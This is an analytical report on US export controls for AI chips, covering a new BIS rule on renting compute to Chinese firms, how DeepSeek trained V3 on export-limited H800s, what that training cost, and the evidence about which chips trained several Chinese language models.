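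The rule restricts the supply of chips and does not treat cloud computing itself as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed its 2009 opinion without abandoning it.

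"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. The number of chips this allows follows from the TPP of each:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s or H800s

The limit is about 2,400 chips for A100s, which have a TPP of 4,992, and 333 for B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000. The table applies the threshold to several clusters, including the one DeepSeek reported using for its V3 model. The rule would not have affected that cluster, because it was in DeepSeek's own possession.

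| Cluster | Total TPP (millions) | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s | 32.4 | 2.7 |
| 4,000 A100s in the USTC tender | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips, if B200s | 83 | 6.9 |
| Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan | 540 | 45 |

Because TPP is proportional to speed, a tenant just below the limit of 12 million TPP can rent about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, whichever chips it uses. At 40% utilisation, that is enough to complete a training run of Qwen2.5 72B's size in about 10 months, or one of GPT-4's size in a little over two years. The threshold would therefore have made renting impractical for most labs that wanted to train a GPT-4-class model in 2024, but would have left plenty of room for experiments and for adapting existing models.

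According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres count together towards the limit if their networks let them share resources and balance work as a single whole. Operators therefore cannot avoid the limit simply by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. The rule also applies when a data centre bought its chips for other customers and later starts renting them to Chinese ones.

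Data centres that already provided more than the permitted amount before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The restrictions would apply to their next chips because the government has no simple way to take back the ones they have. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of these earlier deals contestable, so operators may challenge them.

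The licence requirement has exceptions, including one for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose videos on social media or products in online shops. ByteDance and Alibaba could therefore still rent large clusters for a central part of their business. This exception will be difficult to police, because the same chips can train recommenders or language models, and providers that do not look at their customers' work cannot tell which a customer is training.

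BIS will also decide on applications case by case, without the presumption of denial that applies to shipping the best chips to China. How strict the rule is in practice will depend on how many licences the government grants.

The new control probably does not cover data centres in the United States. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and Tan points out that sales to companies operating inside the United States are none of these. If Tan is right, the reported arrangement between ByteDance and Oracle would still be legal. Tan had warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American ones. The Remote Access Security Act would cover both foreign and American data centres.

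A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the required monthly reports are filed. The exemption applies only to this requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can receive chips without a country licence but still needs a licence if it plans to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

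### The first weeks

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026). The host countries were more cautious. Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using their links with the country to get around other countries' laws, and was discussing the details with American officials (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centre operators should comply.

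*‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and that projects relying on Chinese demand for AI are now at risk. Alibaba warned on 19 November that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres around the world (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*).

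Lenders reacted to the US chip curbs before most data-centre operators had to. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 25 November that banks and funds had slowed or paused financing for data centres serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Four loans worth a combined $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or a lack of lenders, but no deals were reported cancelled.

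## How DeepSeek trained on H800s

DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in its own cluster. That was about a fifth of the 10,000 H800s that Patel and colleagues believe it had access to. V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU, slightly more than the original GPT-4. DeepSeek described the training in unusual detail, so its papers are the best available evidence of how much the H800's slower links hindered training in practice.

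### Which kinds of parallelism suffer

The H800 has the H100's 16-bit speed, but its NVLink connections run at 400 GB/s instead of 900 GB/s. These figures combine both directions, so an H800 can send at most 200 GB/s. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek got about 160 GB/s in practice. Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, which matter for scientific simulations but not for language models.

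The cut did not affect the network between servers. Each of DeepSeek's servers had eight 50 GB/s network cards, one per chip. That was 16 times the network bandwidth per chip of Fire-Flyer 2, High-Flyer's older A100 cluster.

Tensor parallelism, which requires the most communication, suffers most from the slower links. Take an invented model with 70 billion parameters in 80 layers, which represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers. If eight chips split every layer between them, each chip has to do the following for every token and layer:

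- It performs 6 × 875 million ÷ 8 = 656 million operations, which takes 0.66 microseconds at peak speed.
- It takes part in four rounds of adding up results, two on the way forward through the model and two on the way back. This means sending about 115,000 bytes, which takes 0.25 microseconds on an H100 and 0.57 on an H800.

If the chips stop computing while they exchange data, utilisation can't exceed 72% on H100s or 54% on H800s. Engineers can avoid part of this waiting by having the chips compute during the exchange. Real runs stay well below both limits for other reasons, but the H800 leaves less room for inefficiency.

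Pipeline parallelism suffers much less, and data parallelism least of all. Both can also run over the network cards, which Nvidia had left alone.

DeepSeek trained V3 without tensor parallelism, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the H800's limited NVLink speed. It still used tensor parallelism to serve users, in groups of four chips. Tensor parallelism splits layers across chips, so training without it left each chip with more to store. DeepSeek saved memory in other ways, such as recalculating some intermediate results instead of keeping them and storing some of the optimiser's running records as 16-bit numbers.

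### DeepSeek-V2

DeepSeek had already changed its model design with V2, released in May 2024. Its previous large model had 67 billion parameters and used all of them for every token. V2 is a mixture-of-experts model that has 236 billion parameters and uses 21 billion of them for each token.

This design adds a fourth kind of parallelism, expert parallelism. Different chips hold different sub-networks, called experts, and in each layer every token must travel to the chips that hold its chosen experts and back. The model needs less arithmetic but more communication, which suits the H800 poorly because it has full arithmetic speed but slow links.

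For each token, V2 limits this traffic by first picking a small number of chips whose experts suit the token best, then choosing experts only from those chips. *The DeepSeek Series* (Mohanty, 2025) connects this rule with the H800's slow links. V2 also compresses the data it stores about earlier tokens, which saves memory when it serves users.

According to Costello (2025), in *Cost and Efficiency of DeepSeek*, training V2 took about 173,000 H800 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, 42% less than the 300,000 for the 67-billion-parameter model. The table adds V3 and shows utilisation, calculated with the 6ND formula as a share of the H800's peak 16-bit throughput.

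| | 67-billion model | V2 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters (billions) | 67 | 21 | 37 |
| Training tokens (trillions) | 2 | 8.1 | 14.8 |
| GPU-hours per trillion tokens | about 300,000 | about 173,000 | 180,000 |
| Utilisation | 38% | 20% | 35% |

V2 needed 31% as much arithmetic per token as the older model but 58% as much chip time, so its utilisation was little more than half as high. Slow links between chips probably explain part of the drop. Mixtures of experts are also harder to run efficiently on any chip, partly because they break the arithmetic into smaller pieces. The formula used to estimate the arithmetic also leaves out more of V2's work than of the older model's, which exaggerates the drop.

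With V3, DeepSeek recovered most of the loss. V3 requires 76% more arithmetic per token than V2, yet took only 4% more chip time.

### Sending each token to at most four servers

V3 is nearly three times the size of V2. It has 61 layers, and 58 of them contain experts. Each of those 58 layers has one shared expert that processes every token and 256 others, eight of which process any given token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that DeepSeek spread each layer's 256 experts across 64 chips in eight servers, with four experts on each chip.

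Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* shows how much traffic this could have caused. If the cluster sent a separate copy of each token to all eight experts, as 16-bit numbers, the total would be

2 bytes × 8 experts × 7,168 numbers × 58 layers × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 10²⁰ bytes.

Sending the data over 2,048 network cards at 50 GB/s each takes about 11 days, counting only the outward transfer in the forward pass. The results also have to return, and both transfers happen again in the backward pass, which brings the total to about 45 days in a run that lasted less than two months. Epoch AI considers it easy to get an estimate longer than the whole run.

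V3 reduces this traffic by letting each token go to no more than four servers:

1. The model scores how well each expert suits the token.
2. It adds up the two best scores in each server and picks the four servers with the highest totals.
3. It chooses the eight best experts within those four servers.
4. The network carries one copy of the token to each server, and NVLink passes it on to the chips that hold the chosen experts.

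Even without the limit, sending one copy per server would reduce the copies crossing the network from eight to an average of 5.3, because eight experts chosen at random from eight servers would be in 5.3 different servers on average. The limit reduces this to four. V3 also sends tokens out as 8-bit numbers, although the results come back as 16-bit ones. Together, these measures cut the 45 days of network traffic to about 17.

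NVLink was fast enough to pass data between the GPUs in each server. In the time the network needs to deliver one copy of a token's data to a server, NVLink can pass on 3.2 copies inside it, and V3 needs only two on average. DeepSeek calculates that the model could have used up to 13 experts per token without increasing communication time. The main bottleneck in this design was the network between servers, which was no slower than in a typical H100 cluster.

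### Hiding the remaining communication

Seventeen days of waiting would still have been expensive, and the real figure would probably have been higher because networks rarely run at full speed. DeepSeek found that V3's chips needed about as much time for communication as for arithmetic, so doing one after the other would have left the chips waiting for data about half the time.

To keep its chips busy while data moved between them, DeepSeek used DualPipe, a schedule for pipeline parallelism. DualPipe splits the work on each batch of text into four parts: computing attention, sending tokens to their experts, running the experts and collecting the results. Each chip works on two batches at once, one moving forward through the model and the other moving backward. While one batch's tokens are in transit, the chip does arithmetic for the other.

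DualPipe also feeds batches into the pipeline from both ends. In an ordinary pipeline, the last chips have nothing to do until the first batch reaches them, and the first chips wait at the end for the last batch to come back. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compares the idle time:

ordinary pipeline: (P − 1) × (F + B)

DualPipe: (P/2 − 1) × (FB + B − 3W)

P is the number of stages, 16 for V3. F and B are the times a stage takes for one batch's forward and backward work, W is the part of B spent calculating corrections to the parameters, and FB is the time to run a forward and a backward batch together. If F = 1, B = 2, W = 1 and FB = 3, the idle time falls from 45 units to 14.

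An earlier published method, ZB1P, would reach 15 units with the same numbers, so DualPipe's main advantage over it was hiding communication. DualPipe uses more memory because every chip holds two sets of parameters for different parts of the model. V3 had room for this because it spread its experts over so many chips.

Zhao and colleagues published timings for the full cluster. A training step covered 63 million tokens and took 19.9 seconds. The chips were idle in the pipeline for 2.1 seconds, or about 10% of that time.

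### Twenty processing units for communication

Moving data also uses part of the chip. An H800 has 132 processing units, called streaming multiprocessors, which normally do arithmetic. DeepSeek set aside 20 of them to send tokens, pass them between the network and NVLink, and add up the returned results. To make 20 enough, its engineers wrote some of the code in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia chips, and adjusted how many units handled each task as traffic changed.

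The twenty units used for communication were 15% of each chip. Across the cluster, that was equivalent to losing about 310 of the 2,048 H800s for arithmetic during communication. DeepSeek considered this a waste of expensive hardware and asked chip makers to build separate processors for communication.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

The H800 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, as does the H100. The A100 can handle 8-bit integers but not the 8-bit floating-point numbers that DeepSeek used. According to Zhao and colleagues, no large open model before V3 had used 8-bit floating-point numbers for training.

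Training with 8-bit numbers is difficult because each number can have only 256 different values. Software usually scales a whole table of numbers to fit the available range, but then one unusually large value leaves too little precision for the rest. DeepSeek-V3 uses a separate scale for each group of 128 intermediate results and each block of 128 × 128 parameters, so an outlier reduces precision only within its own group or block.

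The H800's 8-bit circuits also keep only about 14 bits of precision when adding up products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, DeepSeek found errors of up to nearly 2%. It therefore moved the running total to more precise 32-bit circuits after every 128 products. It also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including the part that chooses experts, in 16 or 32 bits.

DeepSeek tested the method by training two smaller models on about 1 trillion tokens each. Their training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers. Overall, training sped up less than twofold because the method added extra steps and left some parts in higher precision.

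### What was specific to the H800

Accounts of V3 often present its engineering as a way around the export controls. For much of it, that is only partly true:

| Method | Response to the slower NVLink? | Useful on H100s? |
|---|---|---|
| No tensor parallelism in training | Yes | Less necessary |
| At most four servers per token | Partly | Yes |
| DualPipe | Partly | Yes |
| 20 processing units for communication | Partly | Yes, for the same kind of model |
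| 8-bit arithmetic | No, though it also reduces traffic | Yes, equally |
| Mixture of experts | No, it increases traffic | Yes |

DeepSeek's clearest response to the cut in NVLink speed was to give up tensor parallelism. The limit of four servers takes account of the H800's NVLink speed, but mainly addresses the gap between NVLink and the network. NVLink is nominally four times as fast as a network card on an H800 and nine times as fast on an H100, so sending one copy to a server and distributing it there makes even more sense on an H100 cluster. Zhao and colleagues describe the eight network cards in each server as compensation for the slower NVLink, but H100 servers commonly have eight too.

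DualPipe and the use of 20 processing units for communication would also help anyone training a mixture-of-experts model across many servers. With faster NVLink, DeepSeek might have needed fewer of these units or arranged the model differently, for example by putting more of each token's experts in one server.

Other improvements in V3 have little to do with the links between chips. One is a simple way to spread work evenly across the experts, which matters because the other chips sit idle until those with popular experts finish. After every training step, DeepSeek slightly lowered the scores of overloaded experts and raised those of underused ones. For V2, it had instead added penalties for uneven use to the training objective, which can make the model worse.

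The controls may have mattered more by limiting the number of chips DeepSeek could use. DeepSeek designed its network for up to 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that it connected just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints".

### The run in numbers

The full training of V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours. On 2,048 chips, that is

2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 = 1,361 hours, or about 57 days.

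The main stage, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.664 million of these hours, or 54 days. The training compute for this stage was

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or roughly a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. At the H800's 16-bit peak, the chips could have performed 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in the same time, which gives a utilisation of about 35%.

Other published figures for V3's utilisation range from 23% to 44%. They differ mainly in what they count:

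| Operations counted | Peak speed used (trillion per second) | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND formula | 989 (16-bit) | 35% |
| DeepSeek's count | 989 (16-bit) | 39% |
| DeepSeek's count, with attention to later tokens | 989 (16-bit) | 44% |
| 6ND formula, as used by Epoch AI | about 1,500 (8-bit, plug-in card) | 23% |
| 6ND formula | about 1,980 (8-bit, server module) | 17% |

DeepSeek's higher count includes comparisons between each token and later ones, which a language model doesn't need. The 23% comes from Epoch AI, which assumed that DeepSeek had the version of the H800 that plugs into an ordinary card slot. Zhao and colleagues specify Nvidia's faster version, a module for its server boards, so 17% is the better figure for 8-bit speed.

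The 35% figure overstates how efficiently DeepSeek used its H800s, because it is measured against the chip's 16-bit peak, while V3 did most of its arithmetic in 8 bits, which has a higher peak speed. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on H100s with 16-bit numbers. Willison's *DeepSeek v3* reports that this took 30.84 million GPU-hours, which also works out at about 35% utilisation. DeepSeek got about as much arithmetic per hour from an H800 as Meta got from an H100, but it needed 8-bit numbers to do it.

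Meta used 11 times as many GPU-hours to train Llama as DeepSeek used to train V3, on a similar number of tokens. Nearly all of the difference is due to V3's smaller number of active parameters, which means that Llama needs about 10 times as many operations per token.

Nobody has published a run of the same model on H100s, so we don't know exactly how much the H800's slower links delayed training. The delay was probably modest. Even if H100s had been a quarter faster, the run would have taken 46 days instead of 57. DeepSeek also had to do extra engineering work, which is harder to measure, and the slower links would have delayed a lab with less skilled engineers more.

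### Are the figures credible?

Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek underreported the cost of training V3, although many people suspected in January 2025, when the model became famous, that the company had used more chips than it admitted. If anything, the reported GPU-hours are high for a model of this design, because DeepSeek's utilisation of the chips was unimpressive.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar result using general formulas. It predicts 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, roughly 10% below the reported numbers.

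Both checks rely on DeepSeek's own description of the model and its training. Anyone can verify the model's size, since DeepSeek published the parameters. Epoch AI calculated from the model's settings file that the selectable experts, 256 in each layer, have 653 billion parameters across all layers, which fits the total of 671 billion. Outsiders cannot verify the 14.8 trillion training tokens in the same way, but Epoch AI considers the number normal for a model of this scale.

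The checks therefore show that a cluster of 2,048 H800s could have trained V3 in two months, but they can't rule out that DeepSeek used other chips.

### What the $5.576 million covers

DeepSeek calculated the cost of V3 by multiplying its GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
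| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The price is hypothetical, because DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster. At the same rate, renting 2,048 H800s for a year would cost $36 million. Buying a cluster requires a large upfront payment for the network as well as the chips. Zhao and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's type of network costs $4,390 per chip, or about $9 million for 2,048 chips, which is more than newspapers quoted for the entire model.

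The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that its cost total excludes earlier research and experiments with designs, methods and data, which can cost far more than the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs made up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI and, among Chinese labs, 12.3% at Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and 22.6% at MiniMax. If V3's share was in the same range, its R&D compute cost between $25 million and $58 million in total.

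Cottier and colleagues estimate that a model's whole development takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, which would put V3 at $7 million to $22 million. Denain and Wu reach a higher range by comparing a company's final runs with all its research spending over a year, including work on models it never releases. The lower range is a better guide to what V3 itself required, and the higher one to the cost of running a lab that can build such a model.

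The $5.576 million also excludes salaries and the cost of developing the R1 model used in training V3 to reason. DeepSeek released a finished version of R1, built on V3, in January 2025, and much of the press coverage of R1 quoted V3's cost. Epoch AI estimates that turning V3 into R1 cost about another $1 million in computing time.

DeepSeek had reasons to stress how little it had spent. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* points out that the lab was competing with Meta to be the leading developer of models anyone can download, and that compute figures were an important part of its story. But people who quoted the number without its caveats were mostly to blame for the misunderstanding.

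Cottier and colleagues estimate that hardware depreciation and electricity for GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million. This is the closest equivalent to V3's $5.576 million, and it makes V3's cost about a seventh of GPT-4's. Comparing V3's figure with the $800 million purchase price of GPT-4's hardware exaggerates the difference about twentyfold.

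## Which chips trained which Chinese models

DeepSeek was unusually open about its hardware. Most Chinese developers published test scores, and often the model weights, without naming the chips they had used. The table covers twelve models that nine companies released between October 2023 and December 2024. A few of the early ones, such as Yi-34B, were clearly weaker than GPT-4.

| Model | Released | Chips named by the developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Best evidence on the chips |
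|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu ERNIE 4.0 | October 2023 | | | Company statement |
| Moonshot Kimi | October 2023 | | | Inference |
| 01.AI Yi-34B | November 2023 | | 6.3 × 10²³ | Company statement |
| DeepSeek 67B | November 2023 | H800s | 8.0 × 10²³ | Technical paper |
| Zhipu GLM-4 | January 2024 | | | Filing |
| MiniMax abab 6.5 | April 2024 | | | Filing |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | H800s | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | Technical paper |
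| ByteDance Doubao | May 2024 | | | Press report and inference |
| Alibaba Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | Inference |
| 01.AI Yi-Lightning | October 2024 | 2,000 H100s | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | Company statement |
| Tencent Hunyuan-Large | November 2024 | | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Inference |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 2,048 H800s | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Technical paper |

Eight chip cells and five training-compute cells are empty. Where the developer named no chip, the last column refers to evidence about the company's overall chip supply. Baidu, for example, said it had enough chips in reserve but did not say which ones.

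Most of the compute figures come from the 6ND formula, which requires the numbers of active parameters and training tokens. The five developers with empty compute cells have left at least one of these numbers unpublished. Researchers can also estimate compute from test scores. Epoch AI did so for 11 models of particular interest, including GPT-4o, but it considers such estimates more speculative than most of its others.

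The seven known training compute totals add up to about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than the estimate for GPT-4 alone. About 1,400 H800s could have completed all seven final runs in a year at 40% utilisation. The models with unknown totals may have been larger, but none of these seven runs required an exceptional number of chips.

Yi-Lightning is the only model in the table whose developer named a chip that Nvidia could never legally sell to China without a licence. Kai-Fu Lee wrote in one sentence of a LinkedIn post in October 2024 that 01.AI had trained it on 2,000 H100s in one month for about $3 million. That is about $2 per GPU-hour, a normal rental price, so 01.AI may have rented the chips abroad, which was legal. Lee may instead have written "H100" loosely for the H800, which has the same arithmetic speed and a less familiar name.

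Such gaps are common outside China too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) compiles public information on about 500 large AI clusters worldwide. It estimates that its dataset covers only 10% to 20% of total capacity, and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs.

### Papers about clusters

Companies that say little about their models sometimes let their engineers publish papers about the machines used to train them. The most informative of these papers is *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which describes how ByteDance trained a 175-billion-parameter test model on 12,288 GPUs. The run reached 55.2% utilisation, which is very high for a job of that size.

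ByteDance engineers write that by September 2023 the company had a cluster of more than 10,000 Nvidia Ampere chips and was building others with the next generation, Hopper. Ampere includes the A100 and A800, and Hopper includes the H100, H800 and H20. Whether ByteDance bought its chips before the first export rule or between the two rules cannot be determined from the generation alone.

The speed is easier to work out, because the A100 and A800 have the same peak:

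12,288 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.552 ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

At that rate, a training run the size of GPT-4's would take about 115 days, or somewhat longer for a mixture-of-experts model. ByteDance therefore had enough Ampere chips in one place to train a GPT-4-class model before the second rule. The paper does not link the cluster to Doubao, the model family that ByteDance launched in May 2024. By then, ByteDance was reportedly also renting chips from Oracle.

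Alibaba's network engineers published a similar paper, *Alibaba HPN* (Qian, Xi and colleagues, 2024), about a network that can join 15,000 GPUs. They report that the chips inside each server exchange data at 400 to 900 GB/s. The lower figure matches the A800 and H800, the chips Alibaba could legally buy in 2023. Each chip also has 50 GB/s of network bandwidth, the same as in DeepSeek's H800 cluster, so they are more likely to be H800s than A800s. Alibaba may well have trained Qwen2.5 on clusters like these, but the Qwen team has not confirmed it.

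The evidence is weaker still for Moonshot, the start-up behind the Kimi chatbot. *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that Moonshot's engineers used machines with eight A800s each to test the system that serves Kimi's users. The paper shows only that Moonshot had access to A800s, because a company can serve a model on different chips from those it used for training, as Tencent planned to do.

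### Checking chip-hours against arithmetic

If a developer publishes its GPU-hours, anyone can check whether a given chip would have been fast enough. DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model needed about 4.0 × 10²³ operations per trillion tokens and took about 300,000 GPU-hours. An A100 or A800 running at its full peak speed, which no real training run reaches, could have performed only

300,000 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.4 × 10²³ operations.

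If DeepSeek reported the hours correctly, it must therefore have used faster chips. The same test rules out A100s for V3, because they would have had to run at about 110% of their peak speed during the main training stage. But the test cannot distinguish an H800 from an H100, and the legal question depends on that distinction.

A model's number format is a second way to check which chips trained it. DeepSeek released V3's parameters as 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the A100 and A800 cannot process directly. This fits DeepSeek's account of training on H800s, but it would fit H100s or H20s equally well.

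### What Tencent's code shows

In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) of the University of California, Berkeley, concluded from Tencent's code that the company had trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s and was using A100s and H100s for other models. They presented their work as the first concrete public evidence of how leading Chinese labs get around the export controls.

Tencent released Hunyuan-Large in November 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 389 billion parameters, 52 billion of them active for each token, and it scored 88.4% on MMLU, slightly above the original GPT-4. Tencent published a training script along with the parameters. Gupta and colleagues used the settings in this script to eliminate chips one group at a time:

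1. The script uses NCCL, a communication library that works only with Nvidia's chips. This rules out AMD.
2. It uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia first supported in the Ampere generation. This rules out the V100 and older chips.
3. It turns on GPUDirect RDMA, which lets chips in different servers exchange data without going through the servers' main processors. Nvidia offers this feature only on data centre chips, which rules out gaming cards such as the RTX 4090.

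The remaining candidates include the A100, A800, H100, H800 and H20. The researchers acknowledge that the code can't narrow the list further, because the script uses no features that distinguish the newer generations. Tencent could legally have bought four of these five chips at some point, so the code provides no evidence of a violation.

Even the third step is less secure than it looks, because Nvidia blocks direct communication between gaming cards in its driver software, not in the chips. As the paper mentions, the start-up Tiny Corp. released modified drivers in 2024 that remove the block on the RTX 4090. The small memory of gaming cards, rather than a line in a script, is why it's still very unlikely that Tencent trained such a large model on them.

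A more serious problem is that Tencent wrote the script for other people. In the project's usage instructions (README), which the open-source software catalogue Ecosyste.ms saved in mid-November 2024, Tencent offers the script to researchers who want to fine-tune the finished model, or adapt it with a small amount of additional training. The script's settings may differ from those Tencent used for the original training (pretraining).

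Gupta and colleagues also base their H20 claim on the README, writing that it explicitly names the H20 as the chip on which Tencent trained the model. But the README's training instructions list the H20 as the chip on which Tencent tested fine-tuning. Adjusting all the parameters takes at least 32 H20s, while LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, takes at least eight. Tencent recommends 16 H800s or H20s for running the finished model in 16-bit numbers. The model card, which Tencent published with the parameters, does not mention training hardware.

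Tencent's timings show that the published set-up was unsuitable for pretraining. With LoRA on eight H20s, each step takes about 35 seconds and covers eight passages of at most 2,048 tokens, or at most 58 tokens per second per chip. Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large on 7 trillion tokens, which would have taken more than 15,000 H20s three months at that speed. The set-up is slow mainly because it moves part of the model into the servers' ordinary memory so that outsiders with few chips can use it.

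With efficient software, pretraining on H20s would have been possible but wasteful. The 6ND formula gives

6 × 52 billion × 7 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

At 40% utilisation, training Hunyuan-Large in three months would have taken about 4,700 H20s or 710 H800s. IFP calculated that the supercomputer restrictions allowed about 2,700 H20s in one place, well below the 4,700 needed. Tencent also owned many H800s and planned to keep its fast chips for training. It therefore more likely used H800s for Hunyuan-Large, although no document confirms this.

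*Whack-a-Chip* puts the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, which makes the chip look more attractive for training than it is. Its 16-bit speed, which mattered most for training, is only about 15% of the H100's. The H20's 96 gigabytes of memory are an advantage, as the paper says, because they reduce the minimum number of chips needed to hold a model, but the length of a training run depends largely on arithmetic speed.

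The evidence on the A100 and H100 is more direct, though it comes from other kinds of models. In May 2024, Tencent wrote in the documentation for HunyuanDiT, which generates images, that it ran experiments on A100s and V100s. In November, the paper on GameGen-X, which generates video game scenes, reported using eight H100s. The team had presented what seems to be the same project under Tencent's name in September, but the November paper did not mention the company.

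Neither case shows that Tencent broke the rules. It could have bought A100s legally until August 2022 and kept using them. Eight H100s fit in one server, which the team could have rented or borrowed from a university. The H100 case shows that researchers who had worked with Tencent had access to the banned chip, but not which chips Tencent used to train its large language models.

### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

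DeepSeek's papers reported that V2 and V3 were trained on H800s, and its engineers had used High-Flyer's A100s before that. When the company became famous in January 2025, many people doubted that this account was complete. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said on television that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s and that it could not talk about them because of the export controls.

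Patel and colleagues arrived at the same total a week later but disagreed about what it consisted of. They believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the Hopper generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and had ordered many more H20s. If the rest were H20s, the fleet would look like this:

| Chip | Number | H100-equivalents | Legal to sell to China? |
|---|---|---|---|
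| H800 | about 10,000 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H100 | about 10,000 | 10,000 | No |
| H20 | about 30,000 | 4,500 | Yes, at the time |
| Total | about 50,000 | 24,500 | |

By this account, DeepSeek's fleet had about half the computing speed of 50,000 H100s, and four-fifths of its chips could have reached China legally. The H100s need not have been smuggled either, because DeepSeek could legally have used them in data centres abroad. Patel and colleagues write that the fleet was spread over several locations.

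SemiAnalysis's estimate may still be too high. The firm puts the cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion, nearly ten times what High-Flyer had spent on its first two clusters, although DeepSeek had no outside investors. SemiAnalysis follows the chip supply chain closely, so its estimate deserves some weight, but outsiders cannot check how it arrived at 10,000 H100s. It refers readers to its commercial database for the details behind the chip counts.

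In June 2025, an unnamed senior US official repeated the accusation, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the controls. The official gave no public evidence. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Nvidia had a commercial interest in denying the accusation, and it can't fully track chips after the first sale.

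### Why a large fleet and a small run can both be real

The 50,000 and 2,048 figures could both be true because they measure different things, though much of the argument assumed that one had to be false. The smaller figure is the number of chips used to train V3 for two months, while the larger one covers all the chips available to DeepSeek and High-Flyer for any purpose, including research, trading and serving users. Patel and colleagues point out that AI companies generally own many more chips than they use for a single training run, partly because it is hard to gather them all in one place.

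Ten thousand H800s provide 87.6 million GPU-hours a year. Training V3's final version took 2.8 million, or about 3%. The research that led up to it took additional GPU-hours. If final runs made up the same share of research computing at DeepSeek as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, V3 and the research behind it took 12 to 29 million GPU-hours in total, equivalent to running 1,400 to 3,300 H800s for a year.

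Serving users took a similar number of chips. In March 2025, at the height of its popularity, DeepSeek reported that running V3 and R1 for one day had used an average of about 1,800 H800s and a peak of about 2,200. Adding the average to the upper estimate for research gives about 5,100, roughly half of the H800s that SemiAnalysis believes DeepSeek had.

DeepSeek therefore did not need H100s for anything it is known to have done up to that point. It may still have had some, because outsiders would not see the extra experiments a lab could run with more chips. But people who thought V3 required a hidden stock of H100s overestimated how many chips it needed.

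### What the Nature paper added

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it did not disclose in its paper how much computing the model had taken. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek left this out because it owned more chips than it wanted to admit. They expected R1's reinforcement learning, and generating the training data for it, to have taken a lot of computing.

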